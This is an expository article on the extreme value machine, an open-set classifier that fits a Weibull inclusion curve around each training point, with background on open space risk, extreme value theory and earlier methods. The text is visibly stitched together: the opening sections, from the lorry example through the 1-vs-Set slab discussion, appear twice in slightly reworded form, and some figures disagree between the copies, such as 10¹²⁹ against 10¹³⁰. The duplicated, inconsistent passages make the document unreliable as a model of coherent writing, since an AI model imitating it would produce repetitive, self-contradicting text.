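# The Extreme Value Machine and Weibull Margin Models Fitted to Each Training Point

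## Why a classifier needs limits on what it accepts

The extreme value machine (EVM) is a machine-learning classifier that can label an input "unknown". Most classifiers assign every input to one of the classes in their training data. The EVM fits a probability curve around each training example that falls with distance, and it accepts a new input only where one of these probabilities is high enough. Rudd, Jain and colleagues proposed the method in a 2015 preprint, *The Extreme Value Machine*, and the journal version came out in 2018. The name refers to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample, which supplies the form of the probability curves.

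The four authors, Ethan Rudd, Lalit Jain, Walter Scheirer and Terrance Boult, had worked on the problem before. Boult, at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, had co-written the paper that first defined it formally, and he had contributed to all three of the earlier methods described below. Many of the terms used to evaluate the EVM therefore come from the people who built it.

### Confidence far from the data

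A linear classifier with two classes is enough to show the problem. Suppose two numbers describe each animal, and in the training data cats cluster around (−1, 0) and dogs around (1, 0). The classifier's boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, and each input gets a score that grows with its signed distance from that line, say s = 3x₁. A sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability, p(dog) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

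The classifier gives a typical dog at (1, 0) a 0.95 probability of being a dog, and an ambiguous animal at (0.1, 0) a probability of 0.57. An input at (100, 0), perhaps a lorry, is about a hundred times as far from the boundary as any dog in the training data, yet its probability of being a dog differs from 1 by less than one part in 10¹²⁹. Training correctly placed the boundary between the two clusters, but the formula extends both sides to infinity.

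Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not stop the classifier from labelling the lorry a dog. If the operator discards every input for which neither class reaches a confidence of 0.9, the discarded region is a strip extending 0.73 to either side of the boundary, where cats and dogs are hard to tell apart. The lorry lies outside that strip, so it is not discarded.

The same thing happens with more classes and other formulas. A nearest-class-mean classifier compares an input with the average of each class and usually converts the distances into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the negative distances and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015), pointed out that for an input far from all the means, the nearest mean gets a probability close to 1. With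 squared distances, this happens because the difference between the squared distances to two means is a linear function of the input, so the softmax over two classes has the same form as the cat-and-dog classifier.

In *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (2014), Jain, Scheirer and Boult showed how unknown classes reduce accuracy on handwritten digit recognition, which most people regarded as solved. A standard classifier reached about 98% accuracy when trained on all ten digits. When they trained on only the digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten, accuracy dropped sharply, even with a rejection threshold. They blamed the step that converts scores into probabilities because it assumes that every score comes from a known class, even though an input that belongs to none of the known negative classes may not belong to the positive class either.

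### Open-set and open-world recognition

Known classes are the ones a classifier should recognise. Negative classes appear in training or validation only as examples to reject, and unknown classes first appear at test time. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) distinguishes this task from ordinary classification with a reject option, which still assumes that every input belongs to a known class and declines only the doubtful cases, such as inputs near the boundary between cats and dogs.

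An open-world recognition system collects the inputs it rejects, has them labelled, and adds them to the model as new classes. Bendale and Boult define a solution as a combination of a recognition function with a novelty detector, a labelling process, and an update that adds a recognition function for each new class. They assume that humans do the labelling, though it could in principle be automatic. The update should take little computation. They cite five to six days of processor time to train a network on 1,000 image classes, which rules out retraining every time a new class appears.

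### What "far" means for deep features

Any rule about distance needs a space to measure it in. For images, this is now usually a space of deep features rather than pixels. Deep features are long vectors that a neural network computes for each input, usually in its last layer before the class scores, and that other methods can use to describe the input. In their main experiment, Rudd and colleagues used 4,096-entry vectors from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network.

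Deep features do not solve the problem of the lorry by themselves. A typical network ends in a linear layer and a softmax over its deep features, and Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, note that such networks label images that mean nothing to humans with high confidence. (Their remedy, OpenMax, replaces the softmax with a layer that has an extra "unknown" output.)

Two measures of distance are common. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a Euclidean distance of 45 and a cosine distance of zero. Rudd and colleagues used Euclidean distance on a dataset of letters with 16 features, but switched to cosine distance for AlexNet features because Euclidean distance performed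 poorly on them.

### Open space risk

The formal statement of the problem dates from 2013, when Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed to count the acceptance of remote regions as a risk in its own right. For a single known class, let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns the input x to that class and 0 elsewhere. Open space risk is then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

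S_o is a large ball that contains all the training examples of the class and a lot of empty space around them. The open space O is the part of that ball far from any of these examples. Bendale and Boult define this precisely by drawing a small ball of fixed radius around each training example and counting everything outside the small balls as open. The denominator is the total volume that the classifier assigns to the class, and the numerator is the part of that volume in open space, so the ratio is the share of the accepted region with no training examples nearby. It doesn't measure how often inputs fall in open space, which nobody can know in advance for unseen classes.

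A linear classifier does as badly as possible on this measure. Scheirer and colleagues work it out with a simplified open space. Put the training data in a ball of radius r, put a larger ball of radius R around it, and count everything between the two as open. A linear boundary through the centre assigns half of each ball to the class, so in d dimensions the risk is

$$R_O = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^d$$

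which tends to 1 as R grows. In two dimensions, with an outer ball ten times as wide as the inner one, it is already 0.99. In the 4,096 dimensions of the AlexNet features an outer ball only 1% wider gives a value indistinguishable from 1.

A classifier can reduce open space risk to zero by accepting almost nothing. The 2013 definition of open-set recognition therefore requires a function that minimises the sum of open space risk and a weighted measure of errors on the training data. Bendale and Boult warn that their own method always has a threshold with zero open space risk, but that the classifier may hardly generalise at that threshold.

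### The statistics of the smallest value

A classifier that must stop accepting inputs at some distance from the data needs a way to set that distance. The EVM uses the distances from each training point to the closest examples of other classes. These are extreme values because they are the smallest of many distances.

Extreme value theory began with a similar question about yarn. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (Sagar, Subhash and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Leonard Tippett, who worked at the British Cotton Industry Research Association, noticed that the weakest fibres in a cotton thread determine its strength. Studying the thread's strength therefore requires the distribution of the minimum fibre strength, and the average fibre matters little.

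With the statistician R. A. Fisher, Tippett found that such distributions take very few forms. The Fisher-Tippett theorem concerns maxima. Draw n values independently from one distribution and call the largest ζₙ. Suppose there are constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ such that the rescaled maximum (ζₙ − bₙ)/aₙ settles down to a limiting distribution as n grows, and that this limit is not concentrated on a single value. Then, up to shifting and stretching, the limit belongs to one of three families, where α is a positive number:

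- Gumbel: P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−e⁻ᶻ), with no limit in either direction.
- Fréchet: P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−z^(−α)) for z > 0, with a lower limit and a heavy upper tail.
- Reversed Weibull: P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−(−z)^α) for z < 0, with an upper limit at zero.

Like the central limit theorem for averages, the result gives the family of the limiting distribution for extremes even when the original distribution is unknown. The draws must be independent and the limit must exist. The result is also asymptotic, so Sagar and colleagues caution against relying on it for very small samples.

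For minima one flips the signs, because the smallest of a set of numbers is minus the largest of their negatives. The reversed Weibull, bounded above, becomes the ordinary Weibull distribution, bounded below:

$$P(X \le x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{x}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right), \qquad x \ge 0$$

This form follows from a short calculation. If F(x) is the chance that a single draw is at most x, the chance that all n draws exceed x is (1 − F(x))ⁿ. If F(x) is approximately c·x^κ near zero, for some constant c, then for large n this chance is close to exp(−nc·x^κ), which is one minus a Weibull distribution function. The shape κ reflects how fast values thin out towards the lower limit, and the scale λ = (nc)^(−1/κ) shrinks as the sample grows.

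The useful quantity for a classifier is the probability of exceeding x, exp(−(x/λ)^κ), which starts at 1 and falls to 0. The scale λ sets the distance at which the curve drops, since the probability at x = λ is 0.37 for any shape κ. The shape sets how sharply it drops. With κ = 1, the probability falls gradually, from 0.61 at half the scale to 0.22 at one and a half times the scale. With κ = 10, it falls from 0.999 to practically zero over the same range, which is close to a hard cutoff. The EVM fits this curve separately at each training point and uses it as the inclusion function.

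### Slabs, calibrated scores and class means

Scheirer and colleagues published a first method, the 1-vs-Set machine, with their 2013 definition. It starts with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest gap between two classes. It then adds a second plane parallel to the boundary, on the far side of the known class, and accepts only what lies between the two planes. An optimisation moves the planes in or out to balance open space against training errors. The 1-vs-Set machine would reject the lorry at (100, 0). In tests with training images from one collection and unknown classes from another, it beat linear SVMs by a statistically significant margin in all but one comparison.

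But a slab between two planes still extends to infinity sideways, so the classifier would accept an input at (1, 5000) as a dog. The slab's open space risk tends to 1, just as the half-space's does, if we use Scheirer and colleagues' own ratio of accepted open space to the whole accepted region, because nearly all of a very long slab lies far from the data. They put the risk at zero because the slab fills a vanishing share of a growing ball, but that compares the slab with the whole ball instead of the accepted open space with the accepted region. I think the survey by Geng and colleagues is right that the space each known class occupies "remains unbounded".

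## Why a classifier needs limits on what it accepts

The extreme value machine (EVM) is a machine-learning classifier that can label an input "unknown". Most classifiers assign every input to one of the classes in their training data, even if it belongs to none of them. The EVM instead fits a probability curve around each training example that falls with distance, and it accepts a new input only where one of these probabilities is high enough. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method as a preprint, and the journal version came out in 2018. The method is named after extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample, which supplies the form of the curves.

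The EVM's four authors, Ethan Rudd, Lalit Jain, Walter Scheirer and Terrance Boult, already knew the problem. Boult, at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, had co-written the paper that first defined it formally and had helped develop the three main methods that preceded the EVM. Much of the vocabulary for judging the EVM therefore comes from the people who built it.

### Confidence far from the data

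A linear classifier with two classes can show the problem. Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe each animal, and the training data contain cats clustered around (−1, 0) and dogs around (1, 0). The classifier puts its boundary at the line x₁ = 0 and gives each input a score that grows with its signed distance from that line, say s = 3x₁. A sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability, p(dog) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

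The classifier gives a typical dog at (1, 0) a 0.95 probability of being a dog, and an ambiguous animal at (0.1, 0) a probability of 0.57. An input at (100, 0), perhaps a lorry, is a hundred times as far from the boundary as the typical dog, and its probability of being a dog differs from 1 by less than one part in 10¹³⁰. This happens even though training worked correctly, because the data fixed where the boundary runs between the two clusters and the formula extends the two sides to infinity.

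Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help. If the operator discards every input for which neither class reaches 0.9, this removes only the inputs within 0.73 of the boundary, where cats and dogs are hard to tell apart. The lorry lies farther from the boundary, so the classifier still labels it a dog.

The same thing happens with more classes and other formulas. A nearest-class-mean classifier compares an input with the average of each class. It usually converts the distances into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each class's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) points out that for an input far from all the means, the nearest mean gets a probability close to 1. With squared distances, this happens because the difference between the distances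 to two means is a linear function of the input, so a softmax over two classes has the same form as the cat-and-dog classifier.

In 2014, Jain, Scheirer and Boult showed in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* that unknown classes reduce accuracy even on handwritten digits, a task that looked solved. A standard classifier reached about 98% accuracy when it had trained on all ten digits. When they withheld some digits from training but kept them in the test, accuracy dropped significantly, even with a threshold for rejection. They blamed the step that converts scores into probabilities, because it assumes that every score comes from a known class. This assumption can fail because an input may belong to neither the positive class nor the known negatives.

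### Open-set and open-world recognition

Known classes are those the system should recognise, negative classes appear in training or validation only as examples to reject, and unknown classes first appear at test time. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, distinguish it from ordinary classification with a reject option, which assumes that every input belongs to a known class and rejects only doubtful cases, such as inputs near the boundary between cats and dogs.

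After an open-world recognition system rejects inputs, somebody labels them, and the system adds them to the model as new classes. Bendale and Boult define a solution as a combination of a recognition function with a novelty detector, a labelling process, and an update that adds a recognition function for each new class. Labelling could in principle be automatic, but they assume that humans do it. The update should take little computation. At the time, training a network on 1,000 image classes took five to six days, so retraining whenever a new class appeared was impractical.

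### What "far" means for deep features

Any rule about distance needs a space in which to measure it, and for images this is rarely the space of pixels. A classifier can instead use an input's deep features, a long vector that a separate neural network computes, usually in its last layer before the class scores. In their main experiment, Rudd and colleagues used 4,096-entry vectors from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network.

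Deep features do not get rid of the lorry by themselves. A typical network ends in a linear layer and a softmax over its deep features, and Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, note that such networks give high confidence to images that humans find meaningless. (Their remedy, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" output to the network.)

Two common measures of distance are Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), and cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and so ignores their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a Euclidean distance of 45 but a cosine distance of zero. The choice matters a lot. Rudd and colleagues used Euclidean distance on a dataset of letters with 16 features, but switched to cosine distance for AlexNet features after finding that Euclidean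 distance performed poorly on them.

### Open space risk

The formal statement of the problem dates from 2013, when Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed to count the acceptance of remote regions as a risk in its own right. For a single known class, let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns the input x to that class and 0 elsewhere. Open space risk is then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

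S is a large ball that contains all the training examples of the class and much empty space around them. O, the open space, is the part of S far from any known data. Bendale and Boult define it as everything outside small balls of a fixed radius centered on each training example. The ratio divides the volume in O that the classifier assigns to the class by the total volume it assigns to the class, so it gives the share of the accepted region that is far from any known data. It doesn't account for how often inputs fall there, which nobody can know in advance for unseen classes.

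A linear classifier does as badly as possible on this measure. Scheirer and colleagues work it out with a simplified open space. Put the training data in a ball of radius r, put a larger ball of radius R around it, and count everything between the two as open. A linear boundary through the centre assigns half of each ball to the class, so in d dimensions the risk is

$$R_O = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^d$$

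which tends to 1 as R grows. In two dimensions, with an outer ball ten times as wide as the inner one, it is already 0.99. In the 4,096 dimensions of the AlexNet features an outer ball only 1% wider gives a value indistinguishable from 1.

A classifier can easily reduce open space risk to zero by accepting almost nothing. Under the 2013 definition, open-set recognition therefore means finding a function that minimises the sum of open space risk and a weighted measure of errors on the training data. Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold with zero open space risk exists, but they warn that the classifier may hardly generalise at that threshold.

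### The statistics of the smallest value

A classifier that stops accepting inputs beyond some distance from its training data needs a way to set that distance. The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) sets it for each training point from the distances to the closest examples of other classes. These distances are extreme values because they are the smallest of many.

Extreme value theory began with a similar question about yarn. Leonard Tippett, of the British Cotton Industry Research Association, observed that the weakest fibres in a cotton thread determine its strength (Sagar, Subhash and colleagues, 2024, *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks*). Modelling the thread's strength therefore requires the distribution of the minimum fibre strength rather than the average.

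With R. A. Fisher, Tippett found that such distributions take very few forms. The Fisher-Tippett theorem concerns maxima. Draw n values independently from one distribution and call the largest ζₙ. Suppose there are constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ such that the rescaled maximum (ζₙ − bₙ)/aₙ settles down to a limiting distribution as n grows, and that this limit is not concentrated on a single value. Then, up to shifting and stretching, the limit belongs to one of three families, where α is a positive number:

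- Gumbel: P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−e⁻ᶻ), with no bound in either direction.
- Fréchet: P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−z^(−α)) for z > 0, with a lower bound and a heavy upper tail.
- Reversed Weibull: P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−(−z)^α) for z < 0, with an upper bound at zero.

The theorem is to extremes what the central limit theorem is to averages. We can tell what forms the limit can take without fully knowing the original distribution, provided the draws are independent and the limit exists. The result is also asymptotic, and Sagar and colleagues warn that it may be inaccurate for very small samples.

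For minima one flips the signs, because the smallest of a set of numbers is minus the largest of their negatives. The reversed Weibull, bounded above, becomes the ordinary Weibull distribution, bounded below:

$$P(X \le x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{x}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right), \qquad x \ge 0$$

This form follows from a short calculation. If F(x) is the chance that a single draw is at most x, the chance that all n draws exceed x is (1 − F(x))ⁿ. If F(x) behaves like c·x^κ close to zero, for some constant c, then for large n this probability is close to exp(−nc·x^κ), which is one minus a Weibull distribution function. The shape κ reflects how fast values become rarer towards the lower bound, and the scale λ = (nc)^(−1/κ) shrinks as the sample grows.

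The useful quantity for a classifier is the probability of exceeding x, exp(−(x/λ)^κ), which falls from 1 to 0 as x increases. The scale λ sets the distance at which the curve drops, since the probability at x = λ is 0.37 for any shape κ. The shape sets how sharply it drops. With κ = 1, the probability falls gradually, from 0.61 at x = 0.5λ to 0.22 at x = 1.5λ. With κ = 10, it falls from 0.999 to practically zero over the same range, which is close to a hard edge. The EVM fits such a curve, called the inclusion function, separately at each training point.

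### Slabs, calibrated scores and class means

Scheirer and colleagues published a first method, the 1-vs-Set machine, with their 2013 definition. It starts from a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest gap between two classes. It adds a second plane parallel to the boundary, on the far side of the known class, and accepts only what lies between the two. An optimisation then moves the planes in or out to balance open space against training errors. The lorry at (100, 0) would now be rejected. In tests that trained on one image collection and took the unknown classes from another, the 1-vs-Set machine beat linear SVMs by a statistically significant margin in all but one comparison.

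A slab between two planes still extends infinitely parallel to them, so an input at (1, 5000) would be accepted as a dog. Scheirer and colleagues put the slab's open space risk at zero because its share of a ball approaches zero as the ball grows. But their own ratio divides accepted open space by the whole accepted region, not by the ball. Under that ratio, the slab's risk approaches 1, as the half-space's does, because nearly all of a very long slab lies far from the data. Geng and colleagues also conclude that the slab shrinks the accepted region but leaves it unbounded.

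The W-SVM, or Weibull-calibrated SVM, limits the region it accepts for each class on all sides. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) bases it on a compact abating probability, which is a probability of class membership that decreases as a point moves from known data toward open space. Each class has two SVMs, both able to draw curved boundaries. The first is trained on that class alone, and if its probability for an input is below 0.001, the W-SVM rules the class out. The second separates the class from the other known classes. A Weibull curve fitted to its scores gives the probability that the input belongs to the class, and a reversed Weibull gives the probability that it does not belong to the others. The W-SVM multiplies these two probabilities, picks the class with the highest product, and answers "unknown" if that product is below a second threshold.

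*Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (Cruz, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) compared the W-SVM with an SVM whose probabilities come from a sigmoid. The data were records of network connections, and some types of attack appeared only in the test set. Without rejection, the sigmoid version was slightly more accurate, at 91.1% to 90.1%. With rejection thresholds, both reached 91.5%, since over 95% of the test data came from known classes. The W-SVM scored higher once accuracy on the unknown attacks was given about 7% of the weight in the score. The limits therefore lower the score slightly when unknowns are rare and errors on them matter little, but raise it otherwise. Cruz and colleagues consider the dataset too old to be very informative about modern networks.

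The W-SVM's second threshold is hard to set. Its designers recommend half the "openness" of the problem, where openness is 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + test classes)). With six digits to recognise, the same six in training and ten in the test, openness is 0.13 and the threshold is 0.07. In use, however, nobody knows how many classes will turn up, and Geng and colleagues also doubt that one threshold suits every class. More important for the EVM, the W-SVM fits its Weibull curves only after the SVMs have finished training, and it has no provision for adding a class later.

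Nearest Non-Outlier, the method that Bendale and Boult proposed for open-world recognition, makes the opposite trade. It represents each class by its mean μ, after a learned linear map W into fewer dimensions, and scores an input in proportion to

$$1 - \frac{\lVert W^\top x - W^\top \mu \rVert}{\rho}$$

where ρ is a radius chosen by validation. The score is a tent over the class mean that reaches zero at distance ρ, and an input outside every tent is unknown. To add a class one computes one more mean, which takes almost no time. With 500 known and 500 unknown image classes, the method improved on the plain nearest-class-mean classifier by almost 74%. But every class gets a round region of the same radius, whether its examples are tightly packed or scattered, and however close its neighbours are.

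This left one method that modelled its boundaries statistically but could not learn incrementally, and another that could but, as Rudd and colleagues object, ignored how the data are distributed beyond the class means. Combining the two abilities is hard because a training point that doesn't affect today's boundary can become important when a new class appears next to it, yet keeping and refitting every point is impractical at scale. Rudd and colleagues applied extreme value theory during training, to individual points. Each training point gets a Weibull curve with its own shape and scale, set by the nearest examples of other classes, so the accepted region is wide where those examples are distant and narrow where they are close. The classifier can then discard points that others of their class already cover. Rudd and colleagues present it as the first classifier to learn incrementally with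 curved boundaries, without the kernel functions that SVMs need for them, and with a reach that varies from point to point.

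## The margin distribution around one training point

Training an EVM consists mostly of repeating one small calculation for every training point of every known class. For each point xᵢ, called the anchor point, the calculation produces the shape κᵢ and the scale λᵢ of a Weibull curve.

### Fitting the curve

The pseudocode that Rudd and colleagues published with the method comes down to five steps for each anchor.

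1. Compute the distance from the anchor to every training point of every other class. Points of the anchor's own class play no part.
2. Sort these distances and keep the τ smallest. The tail size τ is the same for all anchors, and the user sets it in advance.
3. Halve the distances that remain. The results are the margin distances m₁, …, m_τ.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the margin distances by maximum likelihood.
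5. Take one minus the fitted distribution function.

If the training data include negative classes, their points are used in step 1 like any others but get no curves of their own. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) trained on three photographs of each of 602 people to recognise and one of each of 1,070 people to ignore. Every anchor therefore had 2,873 distances to take its tail from.

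The halving needs some explanation. If the anchor and one other-class point were the only data, the natural boundary would run midway between them, at half their distance from the anchor. Each margin distance is therefore one estimate of how far the anchor's territory reaches. A new input x′ lies inside that territory if its own distance from the anchor, which nobody halves, is smaller than the margin. Step 5 gives the probability of this, which is the inclusion function:

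$$\Psi(x_i, x') = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i - x' \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right)$$

Maximum likelihood picks the κ and λ under which the observed margin distances are most probable. The Weibull density is (κ/λ)(m/λ)^(κ−1) exp(−(m/λ)^κ), so the logarithm of the likelihood of all τ margins is

$$\ell(\kappa,\lambda) = \tau\ln\kappa - \tau\kappa\ln\lambda + (\kappa-1)\sum_{j=1}^{\tau}\ln m_j - \sum_{j=1}^{\tau}\left(\frac{m_j}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}$$

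Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the scale once the shape is known:

$$\lambda^{\kappa} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} m_j^{\kappa}$$

Putting this into the other derivative leaves one equation in κ alone:

$$\frac{\sum_j m_j^{\kappa}\ln m_j}{\sum_j m_j^{\kappa}} - \frac{1}{\kappa} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau}\ln m_j$$

This equation has no closed-form solution for κ, but its left side increases steadily with κ, so there is only one solution and a computer can find it quickly. Newton's method is a common choice, and OriginLab's *Wblfit* function uses it. If all the margins in the tail are equal, or the tail has only one point, no finite κ solves the equation because the best curve is a vertical drop.

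Replacing the one half in step 3 with another number, the distance multiplier, multiplies every margin by a constant c. This adds ln c to both sides of the equation for κ, so the shape stays the same and the scale is multiplied by c. A distance multiplier of 1 instead of one half therefore doubles the reach of every curve. Günther and colleagues, who made the multiplier adjustable, call the result a "biased margin distribution" because the margins no longer end halfway to the other classes.

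### Five other-class points

Suppose the five nearest other-class points lie at distances 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 from the anchor, and τ = 5. The margin distances are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and the average of their logarithms is 1.0694. At κ = 4.87, the weighted average on the left of the equation is 1.2749 and 1/κ is 0.2055. Their difference is 1.0694, as required. The scale is then λ = 3.28.

The table gives Ψ at five distances and the share of the margins beyond each distance, counting a margin exactly at that distance as half. The last two columns repeat the calculation with τ = 10, assuming that the next five other-class points lie at distances 9 to 13. That fit has κ = 3.35 and λ = 4.75.

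| Distance from anchor | Ψ with τ = 5 | Share of 5 margins beyond | Ψ with τ = 10 | Share of 10 margins beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.914 | 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.523 | 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.1 | 0.570 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.305 | 0.35 |

Ψ closely follows the share of the τ margins that exceed a given distance. This is because the fit treats the margins as a sample and fits a smooth distribution to them, and one minus a sample's distribution function is the share of the sample above a given value. An inclusion probability of 0.52 therefore means that about half of the τ margins are larger than the input's distance from the training point.

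A larger tail widens the region an anchor accepts. Every point that a larger τ adds is farther away than those already in the tail, so the share of margins beyond a given distance cannot fall. In the table, doubling τ raises Ψ at distance 4 from 0.07 to 0.57 for the same data. Very close to the anchor, Ψ falls slightly, from 0.997 to 0.995, because the new curve is less steep. The fit itself does not show which τ is right.

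The inclusion function falls toward zero at the margin, as Rudd and colleagues describe, only if "the margin" means the far end of the tail. At distance 2, halfway to the nearest other-class point, the five-point fit gives 0.91. At distance 4, where an input could coincide with that point, the five-point fit gives 0.07 and the ten-point fit gives 0.57. Rudd and colleagues call this a soft margin and accept that an anchor's curve may extend into space that other classes occupy.

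The softness is useful when the training data contain errors. Suppose a mislabelled point sits at distance 1 from the anchor and pushes the point at distance 8 out of the five-point tail. The margins are now 0.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. A rule that used only the closest point would shrink the anchor's radius from 2 to 0.5. The Weibull fit changes to κ = 2.4 and λ = 2.6, and Ψ at distance 2 drops from 0.91 to 0.58. The curve falls earlier and more gradually than before, but it still extends well beyond 0.5.

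### The Margin Distribution Theorem

Many curves fall from 1 to 0 with distance, and so far nothing has singled out the Weibull. Rudd and colleagues argue that it is more than a convenient choice, on the strength of what they call the Margin Distribution Theorem. It has two premises:

1. There are an anchor point xᵢ and sufficiently many other-class points xⱼ from well-defined class distributions. Each pair gives a margin distance mᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖/2.
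2. These margin distances have a continuous, non-degenerate distribution, meaning one that is not concentrated on a single value.

The conclusion is that the smallest margin distances of xᵢ follow a Weibull distribution. The proof runs as follows:

3. Let z = −mᵢⱼ. The smallest margin distance then becomes the largest z.
4. Given premises 1 and 2, the Fisher-Tippett theorem applies to the largest z. Its limiting distribution is therefore Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull.
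5. Distances are positive, so every z is below zero.
6. Of the three families, only the reversed Weibull has an upper bound, so the limit is a reversed Weibull.
7. Changing the sign back turns the reversed Weibull for the largest z into an ordinary Weibull for the smallest margin distance.

The inclusion function follows as a corollary, since an input at distance d is inside the margin if the margin is larger than d.

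The theorem gives only the family of curves, so κ and λ must be estimated from the data. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, describe the same model using negated distances with an upper endpoint of zero. They dispute both that endpoint and the use of this theorem for a fit to several values per anchor.

### From curves to a label

A trained model holds many anchors for each class, and a new input has a Ψ for every one of them. The EVM takes the largest Ψ among a class's anchors as the probability for that class:

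$$\hat{P}(C_l \mid x') = \max_{i:\,y_i = C_l} \Psi(x_i, x')$$

where yᵢ is the class of anchor xᵢ. It then picks the class with the highest value. If that value is at least the rejection threshold δ, the input gets that class's label, and otherwise the answer is "unknown".

This resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, but here each anchor has its own distance scale. An input can get the label of a more distant anchor if that anchor's curve is wider, or no label at all. Taking the maximum also resolves most of the problems caused by overlapping curves. An input that coincides with an other-class training point gets Ψ = 1 from that point's own curve, which is higher than the 0.07 or 0.57 from the anchor in the table. The overlap matters more in directions where no other-class points lie, because the anchor's curve extends just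 as far there and no other-class point is present to give a higher value.

Rudd and colleagues also allow a variant that averages the k largest values of Ψ in each class. Suppose an input gets 0.91, 0.52 and 0.07 from the three anchors of class A, and 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55 from those of class B. With k = 1 the input goes to class A. With k = 3 the averages are 0.50 and 0.58, so it goes to class B, though a threshold of 0.6 would reject it. Averaging favours classes in which several anchors give high values. They tried k from 1 to 10 on data outside the test set and settled on 4 for letters and 6 for ImageNet, but going above 1 improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

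Günther and colleagues tested another kind of averaging on faces. In one version, they fitted a curve to each of a person's three photographs and took the largest Ψ. In the other, they averaged the three feature vectors and fitted a single curve around the average. The single curve did better when the strangers in the test were people whose other photographs had served as negatives in training, but the three separate curves did better when the strangers were new.

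Training accuracy doesn't help in choosing the threshold δ. Every training point has Ψ = 1 at its own anchor, so with k = 1 and all anchors kept, the EVM labels the whole training set correctly at any δ, unless two classes share an identical point. Rudd and colleagues recommend cross-class validation, which leaves some known classes out of training, treats them as unknown, and looks for the δ that best balances accuracy on the remaining classes against rejection of the omitted ones. For ImageNet they searched between 0.05 and 0.3. For letters they reused the W-SVM's rule of setting δ to half the openness, so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. With 15 known letters and all 26 in the test, that rule gives δ = 0.07.

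These thresholds are low enough that, in the five-point example, a δ of 0.07 accepts inputs about as far from the anchor as the nearest training point of another class.

### What the inclusion function is not

A kernel measures the similarity between two points. Ψ looks like a radial basis function, a kernel that SVMs commonly use to draw curved boundaries. It equals the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γd²), when κ = 2 and λ = 1/√γ, and the exponential, or Laplacian, kernel when κ = 1. Rudd and colleagues nevertheless call the EVM kernel-free, for substantive reasons.

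An SVM needs what is known as a Mercer kernel, one that behaves like an inner product in some space, possibly of very high dimension. One consequence is that if we give each point in a set a weight, multiply the kernel value of every pair by both weights and add everything up, the total cannot be negative, because it is the squared length of a vector. For κ above 2, Ψ fails this test. Take three points on a line, one unit apart, with weights 1, −2 and 1. The total is

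$$6 - 8\,\Psi(1) + 2\,\Psi(2)$$

With the example's κ = 4.87 and λ = 3.28, this is 6 − 7.975 + 1.828, or about −0.15. A Gaussian with the same scale gives about +0.09.

Rudd and colleagues found that the shape parameter κ varied widely on both letters and ImageNet, often exceeding 2, and that its distribution differed considerably between the two datasets. When they fixed κ at 1 or 2 for all anchors instead of fitting it, open-set performance on letters became very poor. This is the best evidence in their paper that fitting κ improves performance, although they give no figures for the experiment.

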